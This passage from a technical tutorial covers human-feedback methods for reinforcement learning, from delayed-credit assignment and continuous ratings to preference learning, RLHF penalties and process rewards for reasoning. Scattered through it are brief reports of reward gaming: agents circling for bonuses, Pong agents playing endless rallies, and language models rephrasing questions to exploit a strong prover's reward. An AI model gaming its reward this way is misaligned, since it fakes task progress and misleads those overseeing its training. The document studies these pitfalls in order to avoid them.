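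Suppose the agent in the corridor takes one step per second. It moves right from A and B, wrongly steps left from C, and then moves right from B again. The trainer presses the disapproval button 3.5 seconds after the start, half a second after the wrong step ends. The table shows how three methods divide the credit. The gamma distribution has a shape of 3 and a mean of 0.9 seconds.

| Time | Move | Uniform, 0.2 to 4 s | Gamma | Shift by 1 s |
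|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | Right from A | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1–2 s | Right from B | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 2–3 s | Left from C | 0.26 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 3–4 s | Right from B | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0 |

With the uniform distribution, the correct move from B gets more of the blame than the mistake, because the agent made that move twice (0.26 + 0.08 = 0.34). With the gamma distribution, the mistake gets most of the blame, but only if the designer guessed the trainer's speed correctly.

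Deep TAMER multiplies the squared error of each prediction by w. With predictions that start at 0, a signal of −1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the prediction for moving left from C falls to −0.13 and the prediction for moving right from B to −0.17. The model can still recover, because a mistake falls within the window nearly every time the trainer disapproves of it, while the moves around it vary and earn approval at other times. But the trainer has to give more feedback to correct the errors in its predictions.

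The prosody study multiplies the feedback itself by w and trains the model on the product. The two approaches differ when the trainer repeats a signal. If the same four moves keep receiving −1, Deep TAMER's predictions for all of them move towards −1, and the weights affect only how fast they move. With scaled feedback, the prediction for moving left from C settles at −0.26 under the uniform weights.

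When signals come close together, one step may receive credit from several of them. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes a version that sums the weighted feedback for a step and trains on the total. According to the survey, researchers have hardly studied which delay distribution works best.

### Shifting the whole stream

If the trainer rates the agent continuously, every step has a rating, and the program can simply shift all the ratings back in time. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) shifted them by two seconds for a bowling game and one second for two faster tasks, after trying different delays on themselves.

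In the corridor example, a one-second shift moves the disapproval to 2.5 seconds, in the middle of the wrong step. A two-second shift would move it to 1.5 seconds and assign it entirely to a correct move. A continuous rating is less sensitive to an error in the shift than a single press, because the ratings just before and after the right moment are usually similar.

The same shift can't suit everyone, because people react at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues found that people with faster reactions trained better agents in a game of hide-and-seek. *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), a paper on the software platform for these experiments, reports the same result for a version of Deep TAMER, which spreads credit over a window. So neither method fully compensates for differences in reaction time. A designer could measure each trainer's delay with a short test before training.

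### What each channel asks of the person

Trainers can also give feedback without buttons or sliders. These channels differ in how much they require of the trainer and how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

| Channel | What the person has to do | How researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Press a key for each judgement | 51 people trained Tetris agents |
| Continuous slider | Watch and rate without a break | 50 people trained agents on three tasks |
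| Progress estimates | Say how much of the task is complete | 78 people gave estimates, but no agent learned from them |
| Takeovers | Watch the robot and steer it when it goes wrong | A real robot learned five tasks |
| Brain signals | Wear an electrode cap and watch | A simulated robot learned from recordings of 12 people |

**Buttons** let the person respond only when they have something to say, so the program has to interpret their silence. The person also can't express a mild opinion with a button.

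**A continuous slider** supplies a rating at every step, which can take intermediate values. Zhang and colleagues argue that moving a mouse over a window is more natural than clicking and distracts people less. But the trainer has to keep paying attention, because if they look away and leave the mouse in place, the program may record an old opinion as a new one.

A **progress estimate** is a person's judgment of how much of the task is complete, from 0 to 100. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared progress estimates with ordinary ratings of quality on the same scale. In an online study with two groups of 20, the group that estimated progress took 22 minutes on average and the group that gave ratings took 23. Neither the times nor the answers to a standard workload questionnaire differed significantly.

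Two further groups of 18 watched a robot make tea. The table shows their average answers at the end of each attempt.

| What the robot did | Progress | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 91.5 | 95.1 |
| Dropped the cup onto the table instead of placing it, but finished | 89.0 | 62.7 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer and stirred without it | 61.3 | 23.1 |
| Failed to pick up the stirrer, then went back for it | 94.1 | 82.0 |
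| Dropped the cup at the beginning and completed one of six stages | 23.4 | 91.0 |

In the last case, people gave high ratings to the robot's final movements even though the attempt had already failed. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to make the same movements without a cup.

People also agreed more closely on progress than on ratings, but the difference was significant in only two of the four attempts with mistakes. The difference was clearer when Yu and colleagues asked 40 passers-by to steer a robot arm that put toppings on ice cream and then judge their own attempts. The average standard deviation was 11.6 for progress and 25.5 for ratings.

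The progress estimates seem well suited to be a potential function, though Yu and colleagues did not train an agent on them. Like a potential, progress ideally depends only on the present situation, not on how the robot got there. Suppose Φ is the estimate divided by 100 and γ is 0.99. Going from 40% to 60% earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.194, and going back loses 0.204, so the robot gains nothing by undoing its work and repeating it. The designer would still have to set the potential to 0 at the end of the task and learn a model to fill in the steps between estimates.

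### Penalties before a takeover

A person who takes control of a robot has implicitly judged what it was doing just before. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, turned this judgement into a shaping reward. Their robot arm starts with a fixed policy learned from 20 demonstrations and learns small corrections to it. Whenever the person takes over, the program lowers the reward for the three steps before the takeover:

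reward = task reward − 0.05 × 0.6ⁱ

The index i is 0 for the last step before the takeover, 1 for the step before that and 2 for the earliest, so the penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. The robot acts seven times a second, so the three steps span less than half a second.

Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalized, which limits the total penalty to about 0.2. Success earns 10 and failure −2, so the penalties are much too small to make failure attractive in episodes that last a few seconds. However, they do not come from a potential function, so a designer who used larger ones would have to check whether the robot could gain by avoiding takeovers instead of finishing the task.

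The robot's five tasks involved inserting pegs, inserting a vent lid, and routing a cable. After ten minutes of training, Res-HIL succeeded in 50% to 100% of trials, depending on the task. HIL-SERL, which uses takeovers to train the whole policy, succeeded in 0% to 90%. By the end of training, Res-HIL succeeded in at least 88% of trials on every task, while HIL-SERL still failed on both versions of the cable task.

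Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the effect of the penalties on the easiest task. The robot reached 100% in 8 minutes with the penalties, but without them it needed help throughout and had reached 92% when training stopped after 30 minutes. Learning from the person's movements mattered more, as the robot reached only 20% when the program stopped training it to copy them.

Taking over from the robot requires more skill than the other kinds of feedback, because the person must be able to operate it. But each takeover demonstrates what to do as well as signalling that something was wrong. On the easiest task, the time the person spent in control fell towards zero as the robot learned.

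### Reward from brain signals

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, called an error-related potential, that scalp electrodes can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) describes in full the system whose feedback weights the previous section discussed. A neural network estimates the probability, p, that the person has just seen an error. The agent receives 1 − p as feedback, multiplied by a weight and added to the task reward.

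A simulated robot arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting four obstacles. Late in training, agents with brain feedback succeeded in 39% of test episodes. Agents with a hand-written reward for following a good path succeeded in 54%, and agents with only the task reward never succeeded. Kim describes the 39% and 54% results as comparable, but success rates varied too much between runs to tell whether the two methods are equally good.

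Kim took the signals from an earlier dataset, recorded while 12 people watched a real robot, and replayed them during training. The participants never saw the simulated arm. For most participants, the network recognised errors correctly 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can learn from signals this noisy, but it didn't test whether someone watching the agent learn would produce such signals.

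Feedback of 1 − p is also never negative, so it can create positive circuits like those described earlier. Subtracting a typical value of 1 − p would reduce this risk.

### GUIDE: continuous feedback and a learned stand-in

GUIDE combines continuous ratings with a model that replaces the trainer when they leave. During training, the trainer moves a mouse over a window to show how well the agent is doing. The program shifts the ratings back in time and adds them to the task reward:

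reward = human rating + task reward

The agent learns from the sum using DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The discount factor is 0.99, so unlike TAMER, the agent adds up future approval.

Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the rating from the state and action. The program sets aside one in five trajectories to check that the network has not merely memorised the others. When the trainer leaves, the network's predictions replace the person's ratings, and training continues.

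Zhang and colleagues recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks. There were three tasks, and the agent saw only images:

- **Bowling:** the agent chose where to release the ball and when and how to steer it. It received a point for each pin.
- **Find Treasure:** the agent explored a maze that it could see only in part. It received 10 for finding the treasure and −1 for each step, and had 15 seconds.
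- **Hide-and-Seek:** the agent had to catch a moving opponent in a maze, with the same rewards.

According to the GUIDE paper, people gave ten minutes of feedback on each task, and the agents then trained for another ten minutes without them. But the time for Bowling was probably five minutes. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), which reused the recordings, gives five minutes for Bowling and ten for each of the other tasks, and the CREW paper gives the same times for its own 50-person study.

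Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with DDPG alone and with a continuous version of Deep TAMER. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the two mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and up to 50% higher than continuous Deep TAMER's. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE led continuous Deep TAMER by as much as 40 percentage points. GUIDE also matched DDPG's performance in half the training time.

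The comparison with DDPG is more informative because both agents used the same algorithm and task reward. Continuous Deep TAMER learned only from human feedback, so GUIDE may have beaten it because of the task reward, the interface or the way GUIDE used the feedback.

Better exploration may partly explain the improvement. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents in Find Treasure uncovered the maze faster than DDPG agents, though the difference disappeared later in training. The early difference may also be smaller for typical trainers, because the GUIDE agents in this comparison were trained by the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests.

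### Why adding the ratings worked here

Adding ratings to the reward, as GUIDE does, does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. The ratings also continue to affect the reward after the person leaves, because the learned model keeps generating them.

In the mazes, the reward sizes probably prevented the worst outcome. Ratings range from −1 to 1, so the highest only cancels the penalty of −1 per step. An agent that wandered with full approval would earn 0 per step, while finding the treasure would earn 10.

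If ratings could go up to 2, an agent that wandered until time ran out in a 15-second episode, or roughly 30 steps, could earn a discounted return of 26 at γ = 0.99. Going straight to a treasure five steps away with the same ratings would earn about 14.5, so the agent would do better to put off finding the treasure. A designer who adds ratings to a reward should make this calculation before training.

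### Evidence that ratings change over time

GUIDE's stand-in assumes that a trainer always rates the same behaviour the same way. Ji and Chen tested this on the GUIDE recordings, using an image-recognition network to find stretches of play that looked alike but were at least 100 steps apart. The same person often rated these stretches very differently. The inconsistency was less obvious in Bowling, where episodes are short and the scene hardly changes.

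Ji and Chen suggest that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. This would fit the earlier evidence that people judge an agent against its past behaviour. But random errors and lapses of attention would also make ratings inconsistent, so plots of similar behaviour with different ratings are not enough to show that people's standards changed. Ratings of the same behaviour would also have to tend to move in one direction over time.

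### Turning ratings into comparisons

Pref-GUIDE uses the ratings only to compare moments that are close together. It changes how the program learns the stand-in and leaves the live training as it was:

1. Take ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds.
2. Compare every pair among them, which gives 45 comparisons, and prefer the behaviour with the higher rating.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, count the behaviours as equally good. On a scale from −1 to 1, this means a difference of less than 0.1.
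4. Move the window along by one rating and repeat.
5. Train a reward model on the comparisons, using the same Bradley-Terry model as VLM-PBRS.

Ten minutes of feedback contain about 1,200 ratings, which yield roughly 10,800 different comparisons.

Suppose that early in training, a person rates exploring the maze at 0.6 and standing still at 0.1. Later the person becomes stricter and rates the same behaviors at 0.1 and −0.4. A model trained to predict the ratings themselves gets conflicting values for exploring, and its training data rate late exploration no higher than early standing still. The comparisons are consistent, because exploring is rated above standing still both times.

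This works only if the person's order of preference stays the same while their standards change. If they start to prefer waiting in one place over exploring, their early and late comparisons will contradict each other, just as the ratings would.

Ji and Chen found that removing either the short windows or the 5% band made the agents do worse. They used the same settings for every trainer and suggest that a short warm-up could find better ones for each.

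### Voting across 50 trainers

Some people give less reliable feedback than others, so Ji and Chen also combined the trainers' judgements. They trained a separate reward model for each of the 50 people and used all the models to compare every pair of behaviours. If 35 models rate the first behaviour higher, 10 rate the second higher and 5 rate them equally, the first gets (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75, counting each tie as half. They then trained a final reward model on these scores.

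After GUIDE's trainers left, the agents continued training for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other tasks.

| Reward model after the trainer leaves | Agents of the top 15 trainers | Agents of all 50 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from one person | Better than GUIDE on all three tasks | Slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure |
| Votes from 50 people | Best on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |

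The top 15 are again the people with the highest cognitive test scores. With votes, the agents also did better in both mazes than agents trained on an expert-designed dense reward. Zhang and colleagues had treated this kind of reward as an upper limit for GUIDE.

In each maze, a single person's model used ten minutes of feedback, while the vote used more than eight hours. But the extra data does not explain the whole improvement. When Ji and Chen trained one model on everyone's comparisons, it did better than voting in Bowling but not in the mazes. Using the average vote also worked better than following the majority, probably because a narrow majority is weaker evidence than a large one.

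### How much trainers differ

Before the GUIDE experiments, participants took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. Zhang and colleagues report that people with higher scores trained significantly better agents (p = 0.001), but the correlation coefficient they print is outside the possible range, so this result needs checking. The CREW study found a positive relationship between test scores and agent performance on all three tasks, but it was significant only in Find Treasure.

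The votes suggest that the differences were smaller than this implies. The 15 people with the lowest scores made up 30% of the trainers, and their models cast 29% to 30% of the winning votes on each task, so these models agreed with the consensus about as often as the others. Lower-scoring trainers may have had more trouble with timing or with keeping a consistent scale than with recognising good behaviour.

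A designer with only one trainer cannot rely on a vote. The designer could instead give the trainer a practice session, as Knox and Stone did in their Tetris experiments, and later replay some of the recorded behaviour to see whether the trainer rates it the same way again.

### Using feedback only when the model is confident

A feedback model always outputs a prediction, even for situations unlike any the trainer has judged. FRESH ignores the model's predictions when they are uncertain. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) tested it on the Atari games Bowling and Skiing.

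FRESH also avoids the problem of delay by collecting feedback on recorded play. A person watches a recording, at reduced speed if they like, and marks actions and states as good or bad. They can also answer that they are not sure or skip the rest of the recording. The method loses live interaction, but it records exactly which action or state each judgement refers to.

The feedback model has ten outputs that predict the best action and ten that predict whether a state is good. Each output learns from a different random sample of the judgements, so the outputs tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones. The program calculates its confidence as 1 minus the standard deviation of their answers. The agent then learns from:

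reward = task reward + 0.2 × action bonus + 0.1 × state bonus

The action bonus is 1 if the agent takes the predicted best action and the prediction's confidence is high enough, and 0 otherwise. The state bonus works the same way for states predicted to be good.

The confidence measure is flawed because it uses the standard deviation of the actions' numbers. Suppose up is action 2, down is action 3 and fire is action 4. If nine outputs choose up and the tenth chooses down, the confidence is 0.68. If the tenth chooses fire instead, the confidence is 0.37, although just as many outputs agree. The proportion of outputs that chose the same action would be a better measure.

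The agent did best with thresholds that accepted about 97% of the predictions about actions and 85% of those about states. It did worse with a stricter threshold that accepted about 85% of the predictions about actions, and with a looser one that accepted about 97% of those about states.

FRESH averaged 187 points in Bowling, compared with about 154 for a human expert, around 180 for Deep TAMER and 70.5 for a standard agent that learned from the score alone. In Skiing, it matched the human expert. With a single output instead of ten, its Bowling score fell below the expert's.

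Judgements of actions alone worked nearly as well as judgements of both actions and states, but judgements of states alone were not enough. This matches Knox and Stone's finding that their trainers' feedback contained more information about which actions were better than about which states were. However, Xiao and colleagues asked about states directly, so the weak result for states can't be due only to trainers adapting to TAMER.

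The bonuses do not fade and are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Early in training, the agent sometimes went round in circles to collect them. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for moves that barely changed the screen. This worked in these two games, but it would punish an agent in any task where waiting is the right choice. They suggest that turning the model's output into a potential would solve the problem properly.

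### How the agent affects the trainer

People's feedback also depends on what the agent looks like and what it shows them. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) had 14 people judge recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy. The robot had either a plain face or a cute one with large, low-set eyes. Half of the recordings showed clear failures.

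People gave both robots more positive signals than negative ones, despite the failures. The cute robot received 2.65 positive signals for every negative one and the plain robot received 1.71. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061), and a larger study would have to confirm it.

Eggers and colleagues also tried to correct for this generosity. Their version of TAMER compares the person's approval with the task reward and, if the person often approves of bad actions, randomly turns some of that approval into disapproval. But this requires a task reward that can be used to judge single actions, and an agent with such a reward could learn from it directly.

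In the FRESH experiments, people gave about five negative ratings for every positive one. Much of what they saw was random play, and the program prompted them to judge it rather than leaving them to offer encouragement. A designer can therefore change the balance of positive and negative feedback by changing what people watch and how the program prompts them.

Showing trainers more information can also change where they give feedback. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained Tetris agents at home for up to a week. Some saw a chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, some saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move, and the rest saw neither.

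| Chart | Extra feedback | Extra training time | Lines per game at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Lines cleared | 165% | 220% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 390% | 128% | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to give significantly more feedback, but neither difference in final performance was significant. The agents whose trainers gave the most feedback had the lowest average score.

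Li and colleagues think that people tried to improve whichever number they could see. The program measured uncertainty by how much the current board differed from boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. Any feedback lowered the uncertainty shown on the chart, whether or not it was right. People who saw this chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many that were probably of little use for learning.

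## Learning from comparisons and training language models

Pref-GUIDE turned a trainer's ratings into comparisons because people's standards change over time. A designer can also collect comparisons from the start by showing a person two short clips of the agent and asking which is better. The program then has to use these judgements of whole clips to work out a reward for each step.

### From choices to a reward

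The program learns a function r̂ that gives every step a number. To predict a choice, it adds up these numbers over each clip to get the totals S₁ and S₂, and applies the Bradley-Terry model, which VLM-PBRS used for single images:

probability of preferring clip 1 = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

The loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. Training adjusts r̂ to minimize the total loss.

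Suppose clip 1 shows the agent in the corridor taking two steps right from A, and clip 2 shows it taking two steps left from D. r̂ is 0.5 for each step in clip 1 and 0 for each step in clip 2. The totals are 1 and 0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if they choose clip 1 and 1.31 if they choose clip 2. If they choose clip 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, r̂ rises by 0.5 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.13 for each step right and falls by the same amount for each step left, which raises the predicted probability to 0.82.

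Both steps in a clip receive the same change because the person judged them together. The program can separate good steps from bad ones only when they appear in many different clips.

### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

Other researchers had already learned rewards from comparisons in small tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. The agent practised while people compared clips of its behaviour and the program updated r̂, its estimate of the reward. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to compare a pair. The program trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. It assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time.

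| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched agents that learned from the task reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Substantial learning on most games, but never passed the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
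| Keeping level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of each episode |

In the robot tasks and the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used the task reward only to measure performance and never gave it to the agents. The last three tasks had no task reward. Their method is reward replacement, as is most later work that learns from comparisons, so the theorem on policy invariance does not apply.

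The learned reward can still help an agent as shaping does. In the racing game Enduro, agents rarely pass another car by chance, so they learn little from the score. People preferred clips in which the agent got closer to passing, and agents trained on these preferences did better than a similar agent trained on the score. In the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons also did slightly better than agents trained on the task reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that r̂ assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

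The designer has to keep collecting comparisons while the agent learns. When training used only comparisons collected at the start, some agents in Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. The early clips showed unskilled play, so the learned reward r̂ captured only part of what winning involves, and these agents could earn high reward without scoring.

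### Comparing clips by regret

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people compare clips by the total reward the agent collects in each. Suppose every step in the corridor gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Two steps right from A and two steps left from D both total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. Most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent walks towards the goal.

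Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead. The regret of a clip is how much return the agent lost by not acting optimally. It equals the negative sum of the advantages of its actions under the best policy. If the environment involves no chance, this is:

regret = best value at the start − (reward during the clip + best value at the end)

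The two steps to the right from A have a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The two steps to the left from D have a regret of −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. With regret in place of summed reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer the steps to the right 98% of the time.

To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to play a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards described as dollars. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for summed reward, while random guessing would have given 0.69. The difference is modest, but the regret model also produced near-optimal policies more often when learning from small sets of these preferences. With large sets, both models did well.

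The regret model depends on people being able to recognise the best action. The researchers made the delivery game hard enough that players often could not, so the model's success there is encouraging, though it is only one game. The virtual dog experiment suggested that people instead judge an agent against its own past behaviour. Neither model is likely to describe every person.

### When an advantage serves as a reward

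If people compare regret, a program that assumes they compare summed reward learns advantages instead of rewards. This is because it fits a number to each step so that the totals predict people's choices, and the advantages are the numbers that do this. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when an agent then adds these numbers up over time.

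Exact advantages work well as rewards. They equal the shaped rewards that the agent would receive with the optimal state values as potentials, so it learns quickly. Optimal actions earn 0 and all others earn less, so the agent gets the highest possible return by acting optimally, whatever the discount factor.

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant error in the learned advantages. Adding the same number to r̂ at every step changes both clips' totals by the same amount, so every predicted probability stays the same. Suppose r̂ is 0.2 too high everywhere in the corridor, with the original reward of 1 at G and γ = 0.9. At D, moving right into G gives 0.2 and moving left gives −0.19 + 0.2 = 0.01. Moving back and forth between D and C forever is worth (0.01 + 0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.81) = 1, which is more than 0.2, so the agent avoids the goal. If r̂ is too low everywhere,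 the agent may try to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing.

The constant does not affect an agent that takes the action with the highest r̂, as TAMER does. At D, this agent compares 0.2 with 0.01 and enters G. In 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences, Knox and colleagues compared it with an agent that adds up r̂. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which agent would do better from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total and whether the task called for ending the episode.

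They recommend taking the action with the highest r̂ if people's preferences follow regret. A designer who wants to add up r̂ can include clips that continue past the end of the episode, with a reward of 0 for every step after the end, which gives the program a fixed point for the constant. In the experiments, this moved the highest r̂ in each state closer to 0, but not all the way.

The constant also does no harm if all episodes have the same length. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because an ending can give the agent information about the goal, but their success with summed reward may also depend partly on this choice.

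### One score for a whole answer

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any complete answer. The last token of the answer receives this score, and every earlier token receives 0. The language model then trains on these scores, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

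In a conversation, an answer affects what the user asks next. Yet designers usually train the model to maximise the score of its current answer, without adding the scores of later ones. Knox and colleagues point out that this sets γ = 0 between answers. Such training ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but is correct if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for what follows. They offer the advantage interpretation as a better explanation of why the procedure works, but did not test it on language models.

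### A penalty that moves the optimum

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people have compared. Designers therefore subtract a penalty when the language model departs from the model it started as:

reward for answer y = r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the current model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

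Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest score. With it, the best policy is:

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The starting model gives the common answer 90% of the time and the rare answer 10% of the time. The reward model scores the common answer 1 and the rare answer 2.

| Penalty strength β | Best probability of the rare answer |
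|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| Very large | Close to 0.10 |

With β = 1, always giving the rare answer earns 2 − log(1 / 0.1) = −0.30, while the starting model earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The best policy gives the rare answer with probability 0.23 and earns 1.16.

A potential-based term cannot change which policy is best, because it adds the same total to every answer to a prompt. The KL penalty can also be split over the tokens, but its parts add up to log(π(y) / π₀(y)), which differs between answers. The penalty is meant to change the best policy, because the policy with the highest score may exploit the reward model's mistakes. It therefore should not fade to 0 during training, unlike the feedback in action biasing.

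### Spreading the score over tokens

A single score at the end of a long answer is a sparse reward. If a 200-token answer gets a low score because of one false sentence, the model needs many scored answers to learn which tokens lowered the score.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide an answer's score among its tokens using attention weights that the reward model already computes when it scores the answer. Each weight determines how much a token contributes to the calculation. Their method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), rescales the weights to add up to 1 and multiplies each by the score to get that token's reward. If an answer with a score of 2 has four tokens with rescaled weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2.

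They argue that ABC is a form of potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the score times the total attention on all tokens so far. Each token's share is then the change in potential. But Ng and colleagues' theorem requires a potential that depends only on the current state. The ABC potential also depends on tokens the model has not yet written, because these affect both the final score and the attention.

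Suppose the model has written the first of two tokens and can end the answer in two ways:

| Ending | Score of the answer | Attention on the last token | Reward for the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Poor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The good ending has the higher total reward, but most of that reward goes to the first token. PPO credits each token only with the rewards from that token onward, so it favours the poor ending. A similar mistake invalidated the original proof for dynamic potential-based advice.

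ABC lets a designer reduce the problem by giving part of the score at the end. With half the score kept there, the good ending gets 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2 and the poor one 0.95. Chan and colleagues still got strong results when they distributed the whole score. They compared ABC with ordinary training and with spreading the score evenly over the tokens. The table shows the average score during training.

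| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarising posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering questions helpfully | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, ABC matched the best score from ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. It also kept training stable when the reviews were long, while ordinary training often failed. When the task was to give helpful answers, an AI judge preferred the ABC model's answers to the ordinarily trained model's 69% of the time. However, spreading the score evenly across tokens achieved most of the gain in average score on this task, so attention may matter less there than having some reward at every token.

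ABC cannot give a positive reward to one part of an answer and a negative reward to another, because attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign. *SCAR* (2025) describes attention as only a rough guide to importance. It instead uses Shapley values, which average the change in score when a piece of text is added to different combinations of the other pieces. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes RED, which trains a small extra model to estimate each token's contribution from the reward model's internal calculations.

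Work from 2026 mostly tries to divide the credit more precisely while keeping the total fixed. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides the score among sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles several rewards at once, such as separate ones for correctness and format. It multiplies each token's advantage by a weight:

weight = (1 − β) + β × relevance / average relevance

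In this formula, β is the share of the credit that depends on relevance. With β = 0.5, a token three times as relevant as average has a weight of 2, and an irrelevant token has a weight of 0.5. The weights average 1, so the answer keeps the same total credit before a final rescaling.

Other methods do not preserve the total reward. *RREDCoT* (2026) observes that, for this reason, several variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) change which policy is best. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the group's average, instead of using a critic. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives every token the full score of its reasoning step, plus an adjustment for that token's influence. Adding up these rewards over time would reward longer steps.

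### Rewarding progress in reasoning

When a model solves a mathematics problem, a program can check the final answer, which gives a true task reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is still sparse, so a process reward model adds a score for each reasoning step. Some designers have asked people to mark steps as correct or incorrect, which is expensive. Others have estimated each step's Q-value, which is the chance of reaching the right answer after taking that step.

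*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the reward for a step should be the change it makes to the chance of success, which is its advantage. A step that lowers this chance by 0.05 from a promising position can still have a higher Q-value than one that raises it by 0.20 from a weaker position, because the Q-value also reflects the steps that came before.

They measure progress with a separate model, called the prover, which tries to finish the solution from before and after the step. If the model π is learning and the prover is μ, the step's effective reward is:

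Q^π(s, a) + α × A^μ(s, a)

Here Q^π is the learning model's chance of success after the step, A^μ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and α sets the weight of progress.

The prover has to be a different policy from the model being trained, because progress measured under the model's own policy would add no information. As in the derivation of COACH, subtracting V(s) from every action's value does not change the average policy update, so Q^π + αA^π has the same effect on average as (1 + α)Q^π, which only makes the updates larger.

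The prover's skill also matters. One way to make a stronger prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows how much progress this prover would measure for a helpful step on two problems.

| Prover | Hard problem, p rises from 0.05 to 0.15 | Easier problem, p rises from 0.3 to 0.5 |
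|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Best of 32 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

With 32 attempts, the prover solves the easier problem whether or not the model takes the helpful step, so the step seems to make no progress. A very weak prover fails either way, so it doesn't show whether the step helped either. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to choose between partial solutions, a best-of-4 prover worked best. When they instead rewarded models with the Q-values of strong provers, the models learned only to rephrase the question, because a strong prover could still solve it afterwards.

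Running the prover at every step would be slow, so the researchers trained another model to predict the prover's progress. They trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems. Progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over training on the final answer alone, with about a sixth of the training samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, so a weak prover can help a stronger model.

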